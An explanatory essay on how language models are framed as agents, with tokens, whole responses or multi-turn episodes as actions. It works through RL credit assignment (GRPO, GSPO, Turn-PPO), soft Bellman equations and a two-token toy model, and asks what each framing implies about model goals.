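# Token, response or episode: what each way of framing a language model as an agent assumes about its goals

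## Three ways to say what a language model's action is

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one token at a time. Tokens are words or parts of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which for Meta's Llama-3 models contains about 128,000 tokens (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. A response is all the tokens that the model produces before control passes to a user, a tool or a grader.

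Researchers often describe a language model as an agent, meaning something that selects actions, but they disagree about what the action is. It can be a single token, a whole response, or a step in a longer series of exchanges with an environment such as a website or a code repository. The same software can be described as picking one word after another or as working through a hundred steps toward a result, and only the second description makes it sound like something with a goal. The question is which description, if any, justifies saying that a language model wants something.

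### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

A new model gets its probabilities from pretraining. Developers collect a large body of existing text and adjust the model's parameters so that, at each position, the token that came next becomes more probable. Pretraining maximises the sum of $\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ over the tokens $x_t$ of the text, where $x_{<t}$ is everything before position $t$. It doesn't use the model's own samples, and every position has a right answer. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as behaviour cloning, the imitation of recorded behaviour.

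Reinforcement learning comes later and uses text that the model wrote. The model produces a response, a grader scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Nobody supplies the right token at each position, and often one score covers thousands of tokens. Yang and colleagues explain that the score can come from a second model that developers fit to people's choices between pairs of responses, a fixed rule such as running unit tests on generated code, or another language model that acts as judge.

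Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from the reference model, the version from which reinforcement learning started. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, writes the combined objective as the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probability distribution over outputs is from the reference model's. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model.

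### The terms of a decision problem

Reinforcement learning is older than language models, and its terms come from a general theory of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces those terms with the example of a thermostat that has to learn to keep a room at 70°F.

- State: the situation in which the agent chooses. For the thermostat this is the current temperature, say 65°F.
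- Action: what the agent can do in that state, here turning the heater on or off.
- Transition: the rule that leads from a state and an action to the next state. The room warms with the heater on and cools with it off.
- Reward: a number that follows each action. The thermostat gets 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.
- Policy: the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, which mathematicians write as $\pi(a \mid s)$. This is the part that learning changes.

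States, actions, transitions and rewards together form a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future, as *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, explains.

An episode is one complete run, from a starting state to an end. The return is the reward that the agent collects from a given moment onward:

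$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. At 0, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent myopic. At 1, a reward at the end of the episode counts as much as an immediate one. The horizon is how far ahead rewards still count towards a choice, so it depends on both the length of the episode and $\gamma$. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all language model training sets $\gamma$ to 1. They point out that a lower value would shrink a final reward more for a long response than for a short one, and so would unintentionally favour short responses.

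### The three framings

In the token-as-action framing, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text plus the token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives the formal version. The transition is deterministic, since appending a token to a string has only one possible result. All the randomness comes from the policy, which is the language model. The reward is usually zero until the last token, which receives the score for the complete response.

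The response-as-action framing treats the whole response as one action, with no intermediate states. A prompt comes from a dataset, the model returns a response, one reward follows, and the episode ends. Specialists call this a contextual bandit problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* stresses that in the standard setup for learning from human feedback, the response does not influence which prompt comes next.

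The episode-level framing adds an environment that changes in response to the model's output. A turn is one response plus what the environment returns, and an episode can have many turns. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a text adventure game in which the model outputs "go south" and the game returns a line of text placing the player in front of a garden. That line is an observation, which describes only part of the game world and leaves its full state hidden. Theorists therefore call this a partially observable MDP, in which the agent has to work from the history of the exchange.

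| | Token-as-action | Response-as-action | Episode-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and all tokens so far | The prompt | The condition of the environment, which the model sees only in part |
| Action | The next token | The whole response | One response in each turn |
| Transition | The token joins the text, with no element of chance | None, because the episode ends | The environment returns new text, often unpredictably |
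| Reward | Usually zero until the last token, then one score | One score for the response to that prompt | A score for the whole run, sometimes with smaller ones on the way |
| Horizon | The tokens of one response | A single action | All the turns of the run |

Zhang and colleagues build their survey on the contrast between the middle and right-hand columns. They describe earlier reinforcement learning for language models as a degenerate decision problem with a horizon of one. The model receives one prompt and gives one response, which always ends the episode and earns a single numerical reward. What they call agentic reinforcement learning has many steps, partial observation and uncertain transitions. Its actions also include operations, such as a search query or a move in a game, that fetch information or change something outside the text. They present the change as a shift from passive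 text generators to autonomous decision-makers.

The contrast is useful, but the number of steps depends on how we define an action as much as on the model. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, according to a figure cited in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026). That paper surveys credit assignment, which means deciding how much of a final reward each token, response or turn receives. Such a solution is one step in the response-as-action framing and about 23,000 steps in the token-as-action framing, but the model is equally autonomous in both.

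### Three choices inside each framing

Each column of the table combines three separate choices: the unit of action, what counts as the environment, and the horizon over which reward adds up. Much confusion about the goals of language models comes from inferring one of these choices from another.

The unit of action is the most flexible choice. In an exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a driver's actions could be movements of the steering wheel and pedals, torques on the tires, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. The car takes the same road under each description. For language models, Zhang nests the options. An episode is a sequence of turns, a turn is a sequence of segments (such as reasoning steps), and a segment is a sequence of tokens. In one setup on SWE-bench, a collection of software repair tasks, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode.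 An observer can describe such an episode as about 64 actions or many thousands.

The choice of action affects what counts as the environment, though it does not fully determine it. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. If the action is a token, the environment includes the tokens the model has already written, even those earlier in the same sentence, because the model cannot take them back. If the action is the whole response, those tokens are part of the action.

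Even with the unit fixed, we can draw the boundary between agent and environment in different places. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives an example from video games, where software shrinks each screen image before a neural network processes it. We can count the shrinking as part of the agent or part of the environment. Many learning algorithms compute exactly the same thing either way, but the optimal value of a state, meaning the best return available from it, can differ. In the paper's smallest example, two situations are equally likely, and one gives a reward of 1 while the other gives 0. If the environment includes whatever makes the two indistinguishable, they become a single state with a value of 0.5.

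A language model raises the same issue with its sampling step. If the random draw of a token is part of the agent, the action is a token and the transition is certain. If the draw is part of the environment, the action is the whole list of probabilities and the next state is random. The program is identical in both cases, so what the model chose depends on where we put the boundary between agent and environment.

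The choice of horizon bears most directly on goals, and it is independent of the choice of unit. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) writes out a training objective for each of the four combinations of action (token or whole response) and task (one turn or many). It reports that the common practice for many-turn tasks is to keep the token as the action, leave the environment's tokens out of the calculation, and train on the reward for the full run. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) states that in such training every token in a run receives the same credit, based on the outcome of the whole run. A token in the second turn can therefore become more probable because of what happened in the fortieth.

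So we can't infer how far ahead a policy aims from the size of its actions. A policy that chooses one token at a time can learn from a return that spans dozens of turns. A chatbot whose developers score each response separately acts in units of several hundred tokens, but its reward doesn't depend on how the user replies.

When each token is an action, the next state within a response is the old text plus one token. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that transitions between tokens are no longer deterministic once an environment is involved. At the end of a turn, a block of text arrives from outside, and the model's last token does not determine what it contains. The token-as-action column in the table therefore describes a single response. For longer runs, it needs the transitions in the episode-level column.

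The model also partly controls the length of the horizon, because its output determines when a response ends and often when an episode does. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, gives figures for a version trained to use tools. Over 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the average run grew from 13.4 to 19.3 turns and from 10,700 to 18,300 tokens, while the task score rose from 47.3% to 53.0%. The report cautions that long runs finish later than short ones, which can distort per-step averages. Even so, a fixed number of turns would poorly describe the horizon in that training.

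### A model with two tokens

The differences are easy to compute in a toy case. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every response is two tokens long, so the possible responses are aa, ab, ba and bb. The reward is 1 for ab and 0 for the other three.

If the action is the whole response, the model makes one decision among four options, and only ab earns a reward, which is 1. If the action is a single token, the model makes two decisions, the first before it has written anything and the second after a or b. A policy that picks each token with probability 1/2 has an expected return of 1/4 before the first token. After a, its expected return is 1/2, because choosing b would complete ab. After b, it is 0, because neither token can produce ab.

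Even when each action is a single token, the best first token can depend on the horizon. No first token earns an immediate reward, so if only the next reward counts ($\gamma = 0$), a and b are tied on the empty page. If the whole return counts, a is better because it leads to a state from which the agent can reach the reward.

In an episode-level version, each token is a separate response, and the environment returns a message between them. The message is blank nine times in ten, and otherwise contains the news that the rewarded string is now aa. A policy that uses the message to choose the second token can get a reward of 1 every time, while one that commits to both tokens in advance can average at most 0.9.

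The toy example also shows how the two kinds of training differ. Suppose half the strings in a pretraining collection are ab and half are ba. A model that fits the collection perfectly will produce each string half the time. Reinforcement learning on the reward above pushes the model toward always producing ab, though the penalty for diverging from the reference model can limit this shift.

### From reward to wanting

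The reward hypothesis in Sutton and Barto's chapter holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. On that view, the framing in each column of the table implies a goal, because it includes a reward.

That makes goals too easy to find. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take four conditions that philosophers have set for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. They argue that an observer can check none of these without a prior commitment, such as where to draw the boundary or which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Their example for goals is a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. An observer can describe it as having that goal, and the description will never fail. A reward of zero everywhere,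 by contrast, is consistent with any behaviour, since every policy maximises it. An observer needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from empty ones. One candidate, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is how useful it is to explain the system in terms of goals.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, though they acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and has no formal proof. "Arbitrary" seems too strong for a trained language model, because its developers, not an observer, decided how far ahead to add up the reward. But that decision describes the training, and the model it produced may work differently. A model that always outputs "ab" may have learned to produce "a" because it leads to the rewarded string. It may equally have learned two separate habits, starting with "a" and following "a" with "b", neither of which involves anything beyond the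 next token. Both explanations fit the same output, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as what the model does once the reward moves to a different string.

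## What changes when the action is a token or a whole response

A developer who trains the two-token model to produce ab can treat each token or the whole string as an action. If a single reward arrives at the end, with no discounting, the best policy is the same either way. The choice matters more for learning algorithms, which have to assign each token a share of the credit for the final score. Some researchers argue that the usual way of assigning credit leaves no real sequence of decisions. If they are right, it makes little sense to talk of a model choosing early tokens for the sake of later ones.

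### The same policies and the same objective

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $T$ is its length in tokens. Any rule for choosing tokens therefore fixes a probability for every response, as long as responses always end, which developers ensure with a length limit. The probabilities of complete responses also fix the token probabilities, because the probability of token b after the opening a is the total probability of responses that begin with ab, divided by the total for those that begin with a. So the token and response framings allow the same set of policies.

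They also give each policy the same score. When every token but the last earns zero, the undiscounted sum of token rewards is just the score of the response, $R(x, y)$. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write the two objectives as equal for this reason. The penalty for straying from the reference model splits up in the same way, because the logarithm of a product is a sum:

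$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Averaged over the model's own responses, the left side is the penalty for whole responses and the right side is the sum of the token penalties. If every policy scores the same in both framings, the best policy is also the same.

### Two derivations of the best policy

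With whole responses as actions, the task for each prompt is to maximise the average score minus $\beta$ times the penalty for whole responses. The solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for $R$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so no other policy does as well.

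The token version needs two functions. $V(s)$ is the best penalised return available from the text $s$ onward, and $Q(s,a)$ is the return available once the model has added token $a$. Before the last token no reward arrives, so $Q(s,a)$ equals $V$ of the longer text. At the last token, $Q(s,a)$ is the score $R(x,y)$. The choice at each point then has the same form as the choice of a whole response, with $Q$ in place of $R$, and so it has the same kind of solution:

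$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}, \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

Specialists call these soft Bellman equations. A Bellman equation defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it, so one solves it backward from the end. "Soft" refers to the formula for $V$, a smoothed version of picking the token with the highest $Q$. (Rafailov and colleagues place the reference model's term inside $Q$, which leads to the same policy.)

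Multiplying the token probabilities along a response gives the response formula. The exponents, each $(Q - V)/\beta$, add up, and every $Q$ except the last cancels against the $V$ of the next state. Only the final score and the value of the prompt remain, so the total is $(R(x,y) - V(x))/\beta$. This matches the response formula because $V(x) = \beta \log Z(x)$.

### The two-token model again

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives each of the four strings probability 1/4. The reward is still 1 for ab and 0 for the rest. The response formula gives ab a weight of $e^1 = 2.718$ and the others a weight of 1 each, so the probability of ab is $2.718 / 5.718 = 0.475$.

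The token calculation starts with the last token. After *a*, choosing *b* earns 1 and choosing *a* earns 0, so the probability of *b* is $2.718 / 3.718 = 0.731$, and the value of having written *a* is $\log(3.718/2) = 0.620$. After *b*, neither token earns a reward, so both stay at 0.5 and the value is 0. The first token is thus a choice between *a*, with value 0.620, and *b*, with value 0, so the probability of *a* is 0.650. Multiplying 0.650 by 0.731 gives the probability of *ab*, which is again 0.475.

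The first token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.650 entirely because of what the model can do next. If the calculation ignores the future, that probability stays at 0.5, the second token's probability after a is still 0.731, and the probability of ab falls to 0.366. So a policy that acts one token at a time can have full foresight. The response formula includes the same foresight but doesn't show where in the string that foresight operates.

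### Where the equality fails

Discounting by token is the simplest way to break the match. With $\gamma = 0.5$ in the example, the first token is *a* with probability 0.577, and the probability of *ab* falls to 0.422. Real responses are much longer, and even at $\gamma = 0.99$ per token, a reward a thousand tokens away keeps only about 0.00004 of its weight. Li and colleagues had this problem with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network, called a critic, to predict returns. When they treated tokens as steps, they had to keep $\gamma$ at 1, because even a tiny reduction made early tokens "effectively invisible" and training diverged. A $\gamma$ of 0.99 worked well once they treated turns as steps instead.

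Rewards for individual tokens can also change the problem. Suppose the developer gives 0.5 for opening with *a* and another 0.5 for following it with *b*. The string *aa* now earns 0.5, and the optimal probability of *ab* drops to 0.427. If the developer also subtracts 0.5 when a second *a* follows the first, every string has its original total again, and the original optimum is restored. Token rewards preserve the optimum when they add up to the response's score, plus or minus a constant for each prompt.

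Even then, per-token rewards can make the optimum far easier to find. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) compares a learner that receives only a total score with one that receives a reward for each token. With a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and responses of length $H$, the first learner may need to try all $A^H$ responses. The second needs at most $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ trials, where a small $\xi$ means that the best response stands out clearly. With two tokens, three positions and $\xi = 1$, that is four trials instead of eight. The rewards in the proof are the log-probabilities that a much stronger model gives to each token, so the gain comes from that extra information rather than from calling tokens actions.

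A third difficulty is limited model capacity. The soft Bellman equations assume that the model can set its probabilities separately after every prefix. Suppose our model's choice of second token cannot depend on the first. Its best policy then chooses a first and b second, each with probability 0.659, which gives ab a probability of 0.434. Both framings still have that same optimum if they score the whole policy. But the token equations require b to have probability 0.731 after a and 0.5 after b, and this model must use the same probability in both cases. The probability it learns depends on how much weight the algorithm gives to each prefix.

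The equality also fails when an environment inserts text. In the episode-level version of the example, a message arrives between the tokens, and one time in ten it changes the rewarded string to aa. The best penalised policy that uses the message averages 0.475, while the best one that chooses the whole string in advance averages 0.418. The cancellation in the derivation fails too. Zhong and colleagues show that it leaves an extra term for each step, equal to the average value of the states that could have followed minus the value of the one that did. This term is zero when a token leads to exactly one next state. With an environment, it measures luck in which state followed, and the token probabilities no longer account for the whole score.

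### Equal credit for every token

Nobody can solve these equations for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so training algorithms sample responses and adjust the model a little at a time. The basic rule, leaving out the penalty, follows this gradient:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

The score of the whole response, $R$, multiplies the adjustment for every token in it. GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same task, replaces $R$ with the attempt's score minus the mean score of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the attempt gets this same value.

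In the string aa, the first token was right and the second was wrong, yet both lose credit. Over many samples, however, the average credit for an opening a equals its advantage, the standard measure of how much better an action is than the policy's average. If the model picks tokens at random, the mean score is 1/4. Before division by the standard deviation, both tokens of ab therefore get 3/4 and both tokens of aa get −1/4. An opening a leads to each string equally often, so its average credit is 1/4. Its advantage is also 1/4, because the expected return is 1/2 after a and 1/4 before it.

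Giving every token equal credit is therefore noisy for a single response but correct on average. Han and Hu state the general result that the response's score can replace each token's advantage without changing the expected gradient. A token that leads to good continuations becomes more likely because responses containing it tend to score well, even though the algorithm never calculates how much each token contributed.

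### Training on samples from an older policy

Developers usually divide a large batch of responses into parts and update the model after each part, so the later updates use text from a policy that has already changed. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each sample by a ratio, its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. GRPO does this token by token. Without the limits it places on the ratios, its objective is the group's average of one quantity per response,

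$$\frac{\hat{A}_i}{|y_i|} \sum_{t} w_{i,t}$$

where $w_{i,t}$ is the ratio for one token, $\hat{A}_i$ is the credit for response $i$, and $|y_i|$ is its length. The limits, known as clipping, remove the incentive to push a ratio outside a band around 1.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, object that the correction should apply to the whole response, because the reward does. Their method, GSPO, takes the geometric mean of each response's token ratios and clips whole responses. They tested it on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. GSPO excluded about a hundred times as many tokens from the updates as GRPO did, yet it trained more efficiently. After a single update, about 10% of the sub-networks used for the same response changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate widely,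 but the response's overall probability was much steadier.

Han and Hu show that token ratios and full response ratios give unbiased gradients for different objectives. The full response ratio, which is the product of the token ratios with no root taken, targets the expected reward of the new policy. Token ratios target a surrogate in which the old policy generates the prefixes and the new policy chooses only the next token after each one. The mathematics therefore does not support inferring from GSPO's success that the response is the true unit of action.

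If we start from the random policy in the two-token model and raise the probability of an opening a to 0.8 and of b after a to 0.9, the true expected reward is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. The surrogate gives only 0.60 because it adds the gain from each change separately, leaving out the extra reward the second change brings when a comes first more often. The two gradients coincide when the sampling policy and the trained policy are identical, so the disagreement comes from using old samples, not from what the model is.

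The exact correction for a whole response multiplies the ratios of all its tokens, so small changes compound. If each of a thousand tokens becomes 1% more probable, the full ratio is about 21,000, and a few such responses can dominate a batch. GSPO takes the thousandth root, which brings the ratio back to 1.01 but makes the correction inexact. In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise that multiplies the ratios only up to the current token. They prove that this is unbiased and varies less than the full product, but the proof assumes that each token's credit depends only on the text so far. In their experiments, every token gets the score of the finished response.

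### Credit by turn

Equal credit becomes noisier as runs grow longer, because one score covers many exchanges with an environment. In Turn-PPO, Li and colleagues' method, the critic predicts the return once per turn. The credit for a response is roughly the change in that prediction from one turn to the next, and every token in the response gets the same credit. The argument for predicting once per turn is that a token-level critic has to learn two patterns at once, single tokens within a response and blocks of environment text between responses.

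The benefit of treating turns as steps depended on the task. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to targets, GRPO training collapsed for both models tested. Turn-PPO reached average rewards of 2.29 and 3.74, compared with 1.93 and 2.90 for PPO with tokens as steps. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the two PPO versions differed by only 0.01 to 0.03.

*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two levels with a critic that predicts returns for both turns and tokens. Each token gets its turn's credit plus the difference between its own credit and the average in that response, so the turn sets the average credit while individual tokens get more or less.

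| Method | Credit for a token | Ratio used with old samples |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The run's score relative to its group | That token's |
| GSPO | The response's score relative to its group | An average over the response |
| Turn-PPO | The change in predicted return over the turn | The whole response's |
| VETTA | The turn's credit plus the token's deviation from the response average | That token's |

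On Sokoban with a reward mainly at the end, Chen and colleagues report success rates of 28.7% for GRPO, 35.4% for PPO with tokens as steps, 78.1% for Turn-PPO and 84.9% for VETTA. In their WebShop tests with the same two-part critic, token credit alone gave 67.4% success, turn credit alone 59.8%, and the combination 72.8%. But success with turn credit alone rose to 68.0% when the critic learned only turn values, which suggests that the quality of the critic's predictions can matter as much as the unit of credit.

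### Is it reinforcement learning in name only?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, draw a much stronger conclusion from equal credit. They argue that the standard setup for training reasoning models is a sequential decision problem in name only, because of two structural assumptions. First, a state is just the list of actions so far, since the text consists of the prompt and the tokens the model has added. Second, the reward arrives only at the end, and the algorithm splits it evenly across the tokens. Together, they say, these assumptions turn the problem into a contextual bandit, in which the model picks one complete response and writing tokens is just how it produces that response.

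They then reduce GRPO to a simpler procedure in a few steps.

1. Drop the penalty for leaving the reference model, on the grounds that clipping already keeps updates small.
2. Assume that the ratios stay inside the clipping band.
3. Move the credit outside the sum over tokens, which is possible because it is the same for every token in a response.
4. Split the group into correct and incorrect responses. With rewards of 1 and 0, all the correct responses to a question have the same credit before the division by length, and so do all the incorrect ones.

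The remaining update raises the log-probability of tokens in correct responses and lowers it for tokens in incorrect ones. Samineni and colleagues call this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. The model writes several answers, a checker sorts them, the model trains on them, and the cycle repeats. The main remaining difference is that GRPO gives more weight to correct answers when the model usually fails and to incorrect ones when it usually succeeds, while the filtered method weights them equally.

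They tested the idea on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics problems, and on Countdown, where the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The figures are the percentages of test problems solved by Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
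| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without the reference penalty | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
| Filtered, correct answers only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Filtered, incorrect answers only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |
| Filtered, both | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

Filtering with both kinds of answer scores within two points of GRPO in three of the four columns and 5.5 points below it in the last. Larger models gave similar results on GSM8K. For Qwen3-8B, GRPO scored 92.1% and filtering scored 91.5%.

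Similar scores do not establish that the two methods produce the same model. When Samineni and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K and then tested it on MATH-500, a harder set of problems, GRPO scored 34.0% and the filtered method 49.4%, compared with 40.8% for the untrained model. Some of the improvement from the near-zero starting scores in the table may also come from the model learning to answer in the expected format, which almost any method that rewards correct answers could teach. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question and 0.0% when the question came inside an unfamiliar template.

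The algebra is sound under its assumptions, but "supervised" is a loose name for the filtered method, which samples from the current model, penalises wrong answers, and keeps the importance ratios and the clipping. With a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, this method is the basic policy gradient from earlier in this section. The reduction works in both directions, so it shows that GRPO is simple, but not that it is something other than reinforcement learning.

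The decisions also remain sequential under the two assumptions. Sokoban is deterministic too, and its starting board and list of moves determine every later position, yet solving it takes planning. The example above shows that, with equal credit, an opening *a* still gains exactly its advantage on average. The bandit and token descriptions are both accurate, and the soft Bellman equations hold for the same optimum.

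Samineni and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that GRPO never estimates what any individual token contributed. Their reduction depends on this, because its third step fails if tokens in the same response have different credit. Under the random policy, a perfect critic would give the first token of aa a credit of 1/4 and the second −1/2, but a filter on whole responses can only raise or lower both tokens together.

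Whether the difference matters in practice seems to depend on the task. On GSM8K, Samineni and colleagues also ran PPO, whose critic can give every token different credit, and it did no better than GRPO, scoring 81.9% against 82.4% with a DeepSeek mathematics model. On Sokoban, uneven credit between turns accompanied a gain of about 50 points. Uneven credit may not explain the whole gain, because Turn-PPO also adds a critic and changes the ratio, and PPO with tokens as steps barely beat GRPO there despite also having uneven credit. Neither paper on turn-level credit tested the filtered method. The reduction is well supported for single answers to short mathematics problems. For long runs with an environment, its first assumption is also false, because the state contains text that the model did not write.

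### Why responses grow longer

Reasoning models often write longer responses as reinforcement learning proceeds. The DeepSeek-R1 paper presents this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect and check its work. Samineni and colleagues instead attribute it to the training algorithm, GRPO, which divides each response's credit by its length. A wrong answer with a credit of −1 gives each token −0.01 if it is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Short wrong answers therefore lose probability faster than long ones. Among correct answers, the same division favors short ones.

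Their measurements on Countdown fit this account. As the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained, its correct answers stayed about the same length, while its incorrect answers first shrank and then grew substantially. This happened with GRPO and with filtering on both kinds of answer, but not with filtering on correct answers alone. *R²PO* (2026), which proposes a different training method, includes a smaller check with a similar result. On 100 GSM8K problems, GRPO lengthened incorrect answers from an average of 281 tokens to 295 and left correct ones at 212.

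However, giving every token equal credit and dividing by length are separate choices. Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, along with the division by the standard deviation, and kept the same credit for every token in a response. Incorrect answers stopped growing ever longer, and performance held up. They also found division by length in several popular implementations of PPO, although the published formula does not contain it, and they suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code. So the growth they removed came from an averaging step, whereas *RL in Name Only?* suggests that it came from treating the response as one action.

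Correcting the ratio does not remove the bias either. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the bias remains in GSPO, and that GSPO's heavier clipping lets correct responses dominate the updates, which pushes responses to become shorter. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct and incorrect answers and saw the same performance trends after applying the correction from Liu and colleagues, so the bias does not fully explain the effects of training on incorrect answers.

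The division by length is enough to make a model write longer and longer wrong answers, and the model need not represent the penalty at all. An observer who said that the model was trying hard, or padding its text to soften the penalty, could therefore be attributing a motive that it doesn't have.

### What the unit of credit says about a goal

We can infer little about what a model aims at from the unit of credit used to train it. Suppose token-level PPO and GSPO both bring the two-token model to its optimum. Both copies then start with "a" 65% of the time and produce "ab" 47.5% of the time, so their outputs couldn't show which algorithm trained which copy. It would be a mistake to say that one copy aims at tokens and the other at strings. The critic that assigned credit to tokens during PPO training is not part of the finished model, and GSPO doesn't use a critic.

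The choice of unit doesn't limit foresight either. Counting a reward that arrives after the second token raised the probability of *a* as the first token from 0.5 to 0.650. We still can't tell from that probability whether the finished model opens with *a* out of foresight or habit, and any set of token probabilities is optimal for some reward, as a later section explains.

The unit of credit does affect which policies training can reach in practice. When a forty-turn run gets a single score, the signal may be too noisy for the model to learn that its second turn mattered, and better credit assignment can help it learn this. Replacing GRPO with Turn-PPO may therefore produce a more capable agent, even with the same reward. But if a developer starts scoring how the user replies, that changes what training rewards, even if the algorithm is still GRPO.

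## Every language model is optimal for some reward on its own text

Solving the soft Bellman equations turns a reward into the probabilities of the best policy. We can also do the calculation in reverse, starting with any language model's probabilities and computing a reward for which they are the best possible. This works for every model, including one whose parameters are random numbers, so finding such a reward doesn't tell us whether the model has goals.

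### From probabilities back to a reward

Before the program draws a token, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The program divides the logits by a number called the temperature, exponentiates them, and scales the results so that they add up to 1. The best policy in the penalised token problem has the same form:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}, \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

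Here $Q$ includes the reference model's term, as in Rafailov and colleagues' work. If $\beta$ is the sampling temperature, the model's logits can serve as $Q$, so they conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward.

Their lemma holds that, for a fixed reference model and a fixed $\beta$, reward functions and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. Going from $Q$ to the reward only takes a rearrangement of the Bellman equation:

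$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) - V(s')$$

where $s'$ is the text with token $a$ added, and $V$ is zero once the response has ended. So every $Q$ has a reward. To see why two different rewards can't share a $Q$, start at the ends of the responses and work backward to the first place where the rewards differ. Everything after that point is identical, so $V(s')$ is too, and the two values of $Q$ must differ there. This proof relies on the fact that a text never returns to an earlier state, because each token makes it longer.

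The lemma matches rewards with Q-functions, which is not the same as matching them with policies. Adding the same number to every logit at some point in the text changes $Q$ but leaves the probabilities alone, so a single policy goes with many rewards. The simplest of them comes from shifting the logits until $V$ is zero everywhere:

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

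All the others have the form $r(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the text that is zero for finished responses. Adding these terms is called potential-based shaping. Along a response, the added terms cancel except for the one at the prompt, so every response to that prompt gains or loses the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

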